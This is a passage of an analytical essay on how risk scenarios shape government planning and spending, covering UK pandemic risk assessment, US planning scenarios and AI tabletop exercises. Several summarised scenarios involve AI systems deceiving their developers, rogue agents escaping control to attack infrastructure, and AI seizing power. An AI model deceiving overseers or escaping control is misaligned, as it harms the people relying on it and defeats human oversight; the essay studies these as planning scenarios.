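In its simplest form, ACH favours a cyberattack. But suppose that only 5% of such failures are attacks, that logs go missing in 60% of attacks and 20% of faults, and that the sudden stop is equally common in both. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the chance of an attack is

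(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.14.

A fault is still six times as likely. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) goes wrong here because it leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with, so it can make a rare and dramatic explanation look best.

### Whether the techniques work

Artner and colleagues at RAND looked for these techniques in 63 intelligence papers. They found some use in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

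That difference exists partly by definition, because a paper built around alternative scenarios has to contain alternatives. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any paper's judgments turned out to be right, and they intended the review as a pilot for a larger one. They also found that many scenario papers did not explain where their scenarios came from, and that some gave warning signs too vague to detect.

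Most experiments measuring accuracy or bias have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or something like it. Artner and colleagues report that in 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College ran two experiments with military analysts. Structured testing of hypotheses made their answers much more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. MITRE's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) found that people's existing beliefs affected how they judged new evidence. ACH was meant for intelligence analysts, but it reduced this bias only among participants who had never worked in intelligence.

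In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without that method (ACH) on a problem where each answer had a known probability. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. Their probabilities were less consistent with one another than those of the other analysts, and slightly less accurate. The possible answers were far from equally likely at the start, and Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem in such cases. The result therefore doesn't show that ACH would fail when every explanation starts out about equally plausible. In a separate study, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias on an intelligence scenario.

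There is far less evidence about the techniques meant to stimulate imagination. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the biases they target. They do cite research in which devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against a group's view, sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

Supporters reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, so accuracy is the wrong test. They also note that experiments usually test the techniques on individuals, while agencies intend many of them for groups. Both points are fair, but a government that funds preparation for one future and not another is still judging which future deserves more money.

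Chang and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018, arguing that most biases have an opposite, so techniques designed to correct only one can push analysts too far the other way. A "What If?" exercise might help an analyst who takes unlikely threats too lightly, but make one who already sees threats everywhere even less accurate. They also argued that splitting a judgment into many small steps can make analysts less consistent, because each step introduces its own errors. Any harm or benefit may be limited in practice, since one in three of the 80 analysts surveyed at one American agency said they never used the techniques.

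### From probabilities to possibilities

Montgomery and Nelson apply these lessons to scenarios about AI and national security. They recommend what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic thinking", which means asking how bad an outcome would be and how it could come about, without first estimating its probability. This keeps officials from rounding a small probability down to zero. They can also consider outcomes for which they have no figures, and learn practical lessons even from an unlikely story, as officials did from the 2001 smallpox exercise Dark Winter.

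But other biases remain. Officials may fix on one scenario and treat it as the standard for the rest, or be so frightened by an outcome that they ignore how unlikely it is. They may also find a detailed story more probable than a simple one, which is the conjunction fallacy. Montgomery and Nelson acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from treating some scenarios as likelier than others.

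They advise scenario writers to change as little as possible about the world, a rule they call a "minimal rewrite of the future". For example, writers should not assume machine learning methods that don't exist or adversaries who adopt AI perfectly. This keeps fantasy out of planning, but it could also exclude real dangers. Military planners dropped the Pentagon exercise partly because it seemed unrealistic. A writer following the rule in 2020 might also have rejected a scenario in which AI agents helped attackers hack critical infrastructure operators, as happened in Switzerland in 2026.

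Montgomery and Nelson's main AI example is the paperclip story, in which a machine built to make paperclips exterminates humanity in a war over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and say it crowds out likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. The example doesn't work well, because the paperclip machine also seizes power, as a way to make more paperclips. Making paperclips is an arbitrary, harmless goal, meant to show that an AI doesn't have to hate people to be dangerous. The story must be less likely than the general danger of an AI seizing power, but it may draw attention to that danger as easily as distract from it. Its absurdity could also make people dismiss the whole subject, which would be a different problem from crowding out.

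Montgomery and Nelson offer no measure of attention or spending to support the claim. The only direct test described so far, by Hoes and Gilardi, found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms, but it did not measure spending. Montgomery and Nelson's other claims have very different levels of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Fear and detail bias people's judgments | Experiments, but not on defence planners reading AI scenarios |
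| People who watch more films about armed AI are more opposed to autonomous weapons | A survey experiment |
| Planners in 1960 concentrated on surprise attacks | A percentage from another article |
| Fiction influenced presidents' views of threats | Historical accounts |
| Agencies that commission specific scenarios come to overrate them | Asserted |
| The paperclip story crowds out likelier dangers | Asserted |

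The historical accounts are more informative than their place in the table suggests, because one of them describes a change in spending. Montgomery and Nelson report that President Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. They don't show that he would have spent less had he not read it. The implausible plot doesn't make the spending a mistake, because vaccines and hospital capacity also help against more realistic outbreaks. Fiction also influenced Clarke, who told the 9/11 Commission that his concern about aircraft as weapons came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings.

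## How official planning scenarios turn into public spending

Many of the scenarios that affect public spending go through an official procedure, unlike *The Cobra Event*, which President Clinton may have come across by chance. British officials write a scenario for each risk, draw planning figures from it and work out what they would need to cope with an emergency on that scale. They then buy some of what they need and test it in exercises. A choice that a few officials make when writing a scenario can therefore affect purchases for years, even if nobody finds the scenario gripping.

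### From a scenario to a purchase

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, describes how the UK government assessed risks in 2019. Officials listed more than 130 risks that could seriously harm the UK within two years and made a government department responsible for each. The department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, estimated how likely it was to happen in the next year, and scored its impact from 0 to 5 on seven scales, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Officials then placed every risk on a grid of likelihood against impact so that they could compare different kinds of risk, such as floods and bombs.

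According to guidance for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, departments filled in the likelihood and impact only after everyone had agreed on the scenario. The likelihood therefore applies only to that scenario, not to the whole class of harms it represents.

Officials don't always distinguish the chance of an event from the chance of its worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It put the worst case at 750,000 deaths. But the 3% covers pandemics of any severity, and the worst of the three, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain. A minister who multiplied the two figures would expect an average of 22,500 deaths a year, which is too high.

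Next, officials combine the worst cases into planning assumptions. According to the 2016 assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), these describe consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or disrupted food supplies. They state how severe, long-lasting and widespread each consequence could be, so a hospital can prepare for a surge of patients without knowing what will cause it. This step can leave out likelihood, as in a version the Cabinet Office published in 2015, which listed worst-case impacts without showing how likely any of them was.

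Officials then compare what the country has with what the assumptions require. In 2026 they did this for 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

Planning scenarios are tied less closely to funding than to other parts of the planning process. The UK Government's *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment*, written for the 2010 defence review, explains that a higher priority does not automatically mean more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough. But the highest-priority risks determined which capabilities came first. In effect, ministers decide how much to spend towards the target that the scenario sets.

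### What Britain prepared for

Pandemic planning shows every step of this procedure, and Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, examined it in detail as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza, which had long topped the risk register. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that gives

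67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Planners could calculate more practical figures from the same assumptions. Between 1% and 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care, or 335,000 to 1.34 million patients. The strategy's aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. That would mean 35,000 to 52,500 extra deaths a week at the peak, and a council could use its share of that number to work out how much mortuary space to arrange. The figures spread widely, and in 2018 Scottish officials produced their own risk assessment largely by replacing the UK's population with Scotland's.

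The government had a second infectious disease scenario, for any new infection other than influenza. The two scenarios were very different in the 2019 assessment.

| | Pandemic influenza | Any other emerging infection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Main assumption | Nobody can stop the spread | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |
| Basis | Influenza | The SARS outbreak of 2002–03 |

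The Department of Health based the second scenario on advice an expert committee gave in 2013. The committee thought an outbreak like SARS was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department put a figure of 200 deaths in the 2014 assessment, and officials repeated it in 2019 but overlooked the committee's warning.

A new virus could spread much further than SARS did, so SARS was not a worst case for this category. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new coronavirus pandemic would kill as many people as the influenza scenario but was a hundredth as likely as a SARS-sized outbreak. It would still cause 41 times as many expected deaths. Officials left out most of the danger by choosing the smaller event to represent the category.

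Each scenario led to its own preparations. For influenza, officials had stockpiled protective equipment, and by January 2020 they had drafted emergency legislation and partly prepared to manage a large number of deaths. For other infections, England had four specialist centres with two beds each, and health officials could trace the contacts of a small number of patients. Public Health England, the agency responsible, considered a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection a "large-scale" outbreak.

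COVID-19 spread like the disease in the first scenario, but slowing it required the methods of the second, on a scale that nobody had planned. The country had no system of testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly, no plan for quarantining large numbers of people, and no framework for comparing border measures. Officials had to build mass testing from scratch during the emergency.

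South Korea had planned differently. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. The UK had only one confirmed SARS case, and the 2009 influenza pandemic was so mild that it gave officials a false sense of security. This fits the evidence that people draw on their past to imagine new dangers, though South Korea and Taiwan also had better evidence that containment could work.

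### Five flaws, and whether the scenario was to blame

Hallett identifies five flaws in how the UK assessed risks. Officials relied too much on a single pandemic scenario. They planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. They paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause another, and to long-term problems such as poor health that leave some people more vulnerable. They also did not connect the assessment closely enough to the equipment and skills the country would need.

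Part of the third flaw was ignoring harm from the response itself. UK output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, but no risk assessment had considered what a lockdown would cost. Officials had assumed that the disease would spread whatever they did, so they had little reason to study measures that might stop it.

Hancock argued that assuming nobody could contain a pandemic virus was a much bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been health secretary for 18 months when the pandemic began, so he had an interest in blaming a policy he inherited. But the distinction is useful, because planning for more kinds of virus would not have helped much if planners had still assumed that containment was impossible.

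The scenario also limited what officials could learn from exercises. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, too late to practise stopping the first outbreaks. Eight months earlier, Exercise Alice had covered a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed quarantine and called for a plan to expand testing, but nobody in the health department considered what the two exercises meant together.

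However, planning for the wrong scenario does not explain all of the failure, because officials did not finish preparing for the right one either. Participants in Cygnus concluded that the UK could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. By June 2020, officials had still not finished acting on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. The board in charge of the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Nobody took responsibility for the 12 actions recommended by Exercise Alice, and officials never wrote the planned briefing on South Korea.

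### The case for the planners

Experts across the West advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it still is, so officials who ranked it first were following good advice.

Katharine Hammond ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020. She told the inquiry that governments cannot plan for everything, so they should build useful capabilities and adapt them quickly. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". The shortage was real, as the Cabinet Office had been forced to put other work aside to deal with at least 32 emergencies since 2009. But writing one more scenario would have cost very little compared with a pandemic, and the country had no testing system to adapt quickly.

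Hallett rejects some witnesses' claim that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Like the 9/11 Commission, she was judging after the event, so hindsight may have influenced her. But the World Health Organization had listed both coronaviruses as urgent research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. Government advisers had also noticed the lack of attention to prevention. Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, raised it with the prime minister in 2013 and with officials twice in 2014.

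The best argument for planning around a single worst case is that preparing for the most severe version of a risk also covers milder ones, provided they need less of the same things. A town with enough boats for a severe flood has enough for a moderate one. But when versions of a risk need different things, preparing for one may not cover another. Planners who expect a virus to spread whatever they do will want hospital beds and mortuaries, while those who think they can contain it will want laboratories and contact tracers.

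### What had changed by 2026

Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk. She also asked it to consider prevention, long-term risks, combinations of emergencies and the country's actual capabilities. In its January reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and noted that departments already had to consider several when assessing a risk's impact. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general response capabilities, the step that most directly affects purchases. It also cited £460 million of new funding for pandemic preparedness and health protection.

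In July 2025 the UK government announced that a review of its national risk assessment method would begin late that year (UK Government, 2025). According to the Cabinet Office, by mid-2026 the assessment still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. Reviewers were considering multiple scenarios, with any changes to begin in 2027. Pandemic planning had moved faster. It now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, and in autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. The "disease X" scenario in the 2026 register still assumes that half the population falls ill, although the government acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower.

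The Royal Academy of Engineering proposed a bigger change, which the government has begun to pilot. Officials would plot each risk's impact against how well prepared the country is for it, rather than how likely it is. This would have exposed the lack of mass testing and would keep planners from ignoring a disaster just because it seems unlikely. Hallett also wants officials to give likelihood less weight.

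But planners with a fixed budget still need to consider likelihood. Suppose two disasters would each kill 10,000 people and the country is equally unprepared for both, but one is 50 times as likely as the other. They would sit in the same place on the new grid, even though money spent preparing for the more likely one would probably save far more lives. The Royal Academy of Engineering accepts that likelihood is still useful, especially for natural hazards and for risks where responders cannot expand their capacity quickly. It suggests that officials could add likelihood to the grid or consider it separately, but it did not investigate how.

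The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method and published an analysis of 26 of them in July 2025. Officials test the country's response capabilities against figures drawn from worst-case emergencies. A risk that never becomes an emergency has no such figure, so officials have no target against which to measure a shortfall. The 2026 rules partly address this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, make each emergency worse. A department could use that rule to justify stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it would find it harder to justify spending on a gradual loss of human influence that leads to no emergency.

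### The fifteen American scenarios

American officials moved more directly from scenarios to capabilities. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the government to set a national preparedness goal. Officials then wrote the fifteen National Planning Scenarios, twelve of them about attacks, and used them to draw up the national list of capabilities.

| Type of scenario | Number |
|---|---|
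| Chemical attack | 4 |
| Biological attack, including attacks on food and livestock | 4 |
| Nuclear or radiological attack | 2 |
| Bombing | 1 |
| Cyberattack | 1 |
| Natural disaster: pandemic influenza, earthquake, hurricane | 3 |

In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that some state and local officials and outside experts had questioned the emphasis on terrorist attacks. Almost three-quarters of the Department of Homeland Security's grant money for emergency responders that year went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 the department's inspector general concluded that its preparedness grants mostly funded preparation for terrorism and gave too little support to preparing for natural hazards.

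Officials drafted the scenarios in 2004 and the list of capabilities in 2005, so neither had much time to affect what anyone bought before Hurricane Katrina. The scenarios are therefore unlikely to explain why the country was unprepared for it. Money had been moving towards counterterrorism since the attacks of 2001. The attacks probably led to both the scenarios and the grants, although the scenarios could then have helped to keep the money where it was.

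The auditors also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the list would be useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Search teams, for example, can rescue people from a building that collapsed in a bombing or an earthquake. The twelve-to-three imbalance in the scenarios therefore does less harm than it appears to, as long as officials buy the shared capabilities first. The list couldn't ensure that they did, because the grants had their own rules about how the money could be spent.

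### Three stories that people credit with changing policy

Stories can also reach leaders without going through a formal planning process. A well-known example is *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's 2016 book *Dark Territory*, President Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June and asked his most senior general whether something like it could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive that set a national policy on computer security and put the National Security Agency in charge of much of it.

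The president's question is good evidence that the film drew his attention to the subject, but specialists had been warning about it for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who later advised the film's writers, described the danger in 1967. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film probably made the directive come sooner, but experts could already describe the problem and suggest remedies when Reagan asked. The directive assigned responsibilities instead of providing money, so it doesn't show that a story changed a budget.

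There is better evidence that *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about a terrorist with an engineered virus, affected spending. Clinton asked officials whether its plot was plausible and discussed biological weapons with a group of scientists in April 1998. In June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. In January 1999 he announced that his next budget would include nearly $1.4 billion for protection against such attacks, more than double the amount two years earlier.

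However, the government had other reasons to act before the novel came out. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to train American cities to respond to similar attacks. The novel may have made Clinton ask for more money or ask sooner, but nobody can tell how much of the increase it caused.

The third case is Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise held over two days in June 2001. Former senior officials played the president's advisers during a smallpox attack that began in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. They had 12 million doses of vaccine and soon began to run out. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, but a study published later that year estimated about four to six. Assuming ten instead of five produces eight times as many new cases by the third round of infection,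 so the shortage in the exercise may have been worse than it would be in a real attack.

Terrorists attacked New York and Washington in September 2001, and letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn. By the end of the year, the US government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for most of the population. People sometimes credit the Dark Winter exercise for the order, but the attacks may also explain it. The health department's approximate bioterrorism budget shows when the money came.

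| Budget year | Amount | When officials set it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.3 billion | Before Dark Winter |
| 2002, original request | $0.35 billion | Before Dark Winter |
| 2002, final | $3 billion | After the September attacks and the anthrax letters |
| 2003, request | $4.3 billion | Early 2002 |

The government announced no comparable increase in the eleven weeks between Dark Winter and the September attacks. This is only weak evidence that the exercise would have had little effect by itself, because budgets rarely change that quickly. But the increase followed real attacks, so the exercise doesn't explain its timing.

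Dark Winter could still have influenced what the money bought. Smallpox vaccine gives no protection against anthrax, so the anthrax letters alone don't explain why the government asked in October for $509 million to buy it. Participants had described the exercise to Congress in July. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, because officials feared that other countries had kept the virus as a weapon. That existing programme was easy to expand when the money arrived, and in November 2001 the government signed a contract for 155 million more doses.

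### An accurate exercise with little follow-up

A realistic scenario is not enough to change spending, as New Orleans's lack of preparation for Katrina showed. In July 2004, about 300 federal, state and local officials spent several days in Baton Rouge working through Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that sent water over the levees and flooded the city. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had hired a contractor, IEM, to work out the consequences in detail, and many of its figures were close to what happened 13 months later. The exercise projected that about 786,000 people in Louisiana would lose electricity, and about 881,000 had none the day after Katrina. It also projected that 55,000 people would be in public shelters before the storm arrived, close to the actual number of about 60,000.

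IEM's biggest error was predicting more than 60,000 deaths. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because far more people left the city than the planners had assumed. This overestimate made the scenario more alarming, so it can't explain why officials did so little with the scenario.

Planning continued after the 2004 session. Officials had a draft plan by January 2005, but many parts were unfinished, including arrangements for moving people who had no transport. FEMA cancelled most of the workshops scheduled for the first half of 2005, saying it could not pay its employees' travel costs. At a Senate hearing in 2006, Senator Susan Collins said the shortfall was less than $15,000. Workshops resumed in the summer of 2005, and officials were still working on the plan when Katrina struck. Rescuers did use parts of it, such as the arrangements for taking patients to temporary medical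 centres.

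## What AI scenario exercises contain and what they change

Officials could check Hurricane Pam against a real storm 13 months later. Nobody can yet do that for most exercises about advanced AI, so a lot depends on which futures the designers choose and what players take away from them. These exercises are no longer rare. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

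Some groups write one detailed story, while others run a role-playing game, simulate a short crisis or describe several contrasting futures. The format affects which risks an exercise includes.

### A story and a game

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with two endings. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and researchers find signs that the company's newest system is deceiving them. A small committee then decides whether the company should slow down. In one ending, the company carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people survive, though a few of them hold enormous power.

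AI 2027 was written one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025. When its writers reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome, and they added the more hopeful ending after finishing the other one. Writing in this order makes it hard to skip steps, because whatever happens in 2027 has to follow from the situation at the end of 2026. But the writers choose only one continuation at each step, so the reader learns little about the ones they rejected.

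Players supply more of the content in the game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the game after 43 runs. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between kinds of AI, without knowing what the other teams are doing. The facilitator then works out the combined results of their moves and tells the players what has happened to the world. Teams have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), and can keep some moves secret. A team wins under certain conditions, and everybody loses under others.

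The policy actions are open-ended, so a team can propose a treaty, nationalise a company or try something the designers never thought of. A game also covers enough imagined time for elections and computer chip shortages to matter, so slow changes can build up in ways they can't in a simulation of a week-long crisis. The game includes harms from ordinary uses of AI, and players can try to reduce them. But the designers built it around a race to develop advanced AI, and players with only two actions a turn will struggle to give attention to harms unrelated to that race.

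### Two hours in the situation room

RAND's AI exercises use a format it calls "The Day After". RAND had used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons and later, as *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, for an imaginary crisis involving attacks on information systems. The AI version lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play members of the National Security Council's principals committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, by the time RAND published its first report on them in October 2025. All the reports share the main title *Infinite Potential*.

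*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. An attack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

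Every scenario in the series has to include an acute crisis for American national or economic security. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are otherwise much as they are today. This leaves very little room for a risk like gradual disempowerment, which would take years. A two-hour session with 14 players also gives each of them less than nine minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for briefings, so players have to be able to grasp the crisis quickly.

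The designers start with a crisis because they doubt that the US government will deal with the problems of AGI in advance, and expect its policy to develop in response to specific incidents. If they are right, it makes sense to rehearse incidents. But a government that acts only after incidents is also the most likely to miss a harm that never causes one, and rehearsing more incidents won't help it notice such harms.

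### The pull of a good story

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "good-story bias". He argued that people get their sense of which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, so they should suspect that they overrate futures that make good stories. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and with nobody to fight. Such an ending would be less entertaining than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but Bostrom thought it could be much more probable.

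Exercise designers have some of the same needs as film-makers, because players must have something to decide and a reason to care about it. In *AI 2027*, the future of the world depends on one committee's decision. It would be harder to make a scene out of thousands of companies each handing a little more work to AI. A two-hour game needs a scene even more than a written story does, because the players have to take part in it.

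Bostrom argued for this bias but did not test it, though Young and Carpenter's survey on films and autonomous weapons gives his argument some support. It is also easy to suspect the bias everywhere. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, which is a good reason whether or not the resulting scenario is exciting. An exciting scenario may still be the right one to study, but the bias is a reason to check how it was chosen.

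### Sets of contrasting futures

A set of scenarios can describe a condition that lasts for years, so it has more room for diffuse risks. The UK Government Office for Science built its five scenarios for 2030 by varying six uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in 2025, ranging from AI progress levelling off to a rapid take-off.

Even a varied set of scenarios leaves out most possibilities. If each of the six British uncertainties could turn out in only two ways, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and five scenarios would cover less than 8% of them. Some of the other 59 would make no sense, and 64 reports would be too many to read, so someone has to choose which five to write. Good-story bias could affect that choice as much as it affects the plot of a single story.

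People can also narrow a set of scenarios when they act on it. *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a full-day exercise that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report covers a range of futures but recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging ones, because they are becoming more plausible, could arrive soon and would do great damage. Those are reasonable grounds for starting with the worst futures, but they also mean that a department could read about several futures and spend money on only one or two.

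### When the subject is slow change

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report from November 2026, is the best evidence that crisis exercises can deal with diffuse risks. It covers 26 games about economic disruption, which people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers so quickly that existing safety nets might not cope. RAND's reports on rogue agents, an AI-designed virus and a Chinese AGI programme cover 20 games between them. More than half of these 46 games were therefore about economic disruption, which counts against the claim that scenario exercises ignore slow economic harm.

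However, one of the two scenarios RAND used is called Economic Crisis, and the games deal with a period in which economic stability and social legitimacy might collapse. A slower version, in which wages fall a little each year and no safety net fails suddenly, would be much harder to play. The format seems able to include a diffuse risk if the designers speed it up into an emergency. Players then have more reason to think about emergency payments and public order than about what the tax system should look like after ten years of gradual change.

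A written story can speed things up in the same way. Citrini Research's "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" describes AI agents replacing office workers, who then spend less, which shrinks the economy further. In the story, nothing naturally slows the decline because AI doesn't buy anything. Built In's *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* calls it a useful provocation, but warns that almost any future can feel believable when uncertainty is this high. The story's date and downward spiral seem to be enough to hold readers' interest, even without an attacker or an explosion.

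*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses an economic model to work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the United States by 2030. Its scenarios are not built around a crisis. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

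These figures are concrete but not dramatic. Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments depending less on their citizens' work, and an official could track the share of income that goes to workers from year to year. The model can't show whether citizens would lose political influence as that share fell. Korinek and colleagues also asked American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers matched the middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030. So at least some people can form an expectation about gradual change when asked for numbers.

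### Whether players ask for what the scenario needs

Players' recommendations followed the scenario they had played. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In their scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, gave six groups a scenario in which China has a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals had used a government-backed AI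 model for cyberattacks.

| Scenario | Games | What players emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed virus causes a pandemic | 10 | Disease surveillance and early warning |
| Rogue AI agents attack infrastructure | 4 | Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, a response plan |
| China tries to build AGI within a year | 6 | Understanding the latest AI, a framework for working with AI companies |
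| Criminals use AI for cyberattacks in Europe | 3 | Thresholds for declaring a crisis, reviews of cyberdefences, independent testing of AI |
| AI disrupts the economy | 26 | Job losses that could overwhelm safety nets |

This is to be expected, because the exercises are meant to find out what people would want in a particular crisis. Biological surveillance came first among the things that would help in a pandemic, but nobody asked those 119 people whether it should come before stronger water systems or help for displaced workers. Adding up the requests from every exercise wouldn't answer that question either, because it would weight each scenario by how often RAND happened to run it.

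Some requests appear in several scenarios. Players facing rogue agents, a Chinese AGI programme and European cybercriminals all wanted governments to understand AI systems better, and the European officials were uneasy about relying on a developer's own account of its model. This agreement makes improving governments' understanding of AI safer to fund than most requests, though it would be stronger evidence if the exercises were more independent. Smith worked on all four RAND reports about American games, and the European team, though made up of other people, used the same method.

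Players' choices depended on the beliefs they brought with them as well as on the scenario. In the exercise about China, all the players received the same briefing. Those who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

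A single detail could also reverse a recommendation. Smith and colleagues did not tell players at first who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so while the attacker was unknown, they looked for measures that would be useful in either case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Planners would not have seen this conflict in a scenario that named the attacker at the start.

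The mix of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four rogue-agent exercises, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. All 11 players in the last exercise came from government, but the other three groups were mostly people who study such problems for a living.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

The technology companies in Intelligence Rising usually ended up racing each other. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority in private. American and Chinese companies sided with their own countries. Teams constantly stole AI models and research secrets. Policy was slow and mostly reactive, and companies or countries seldom cooperated until a government forced them to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

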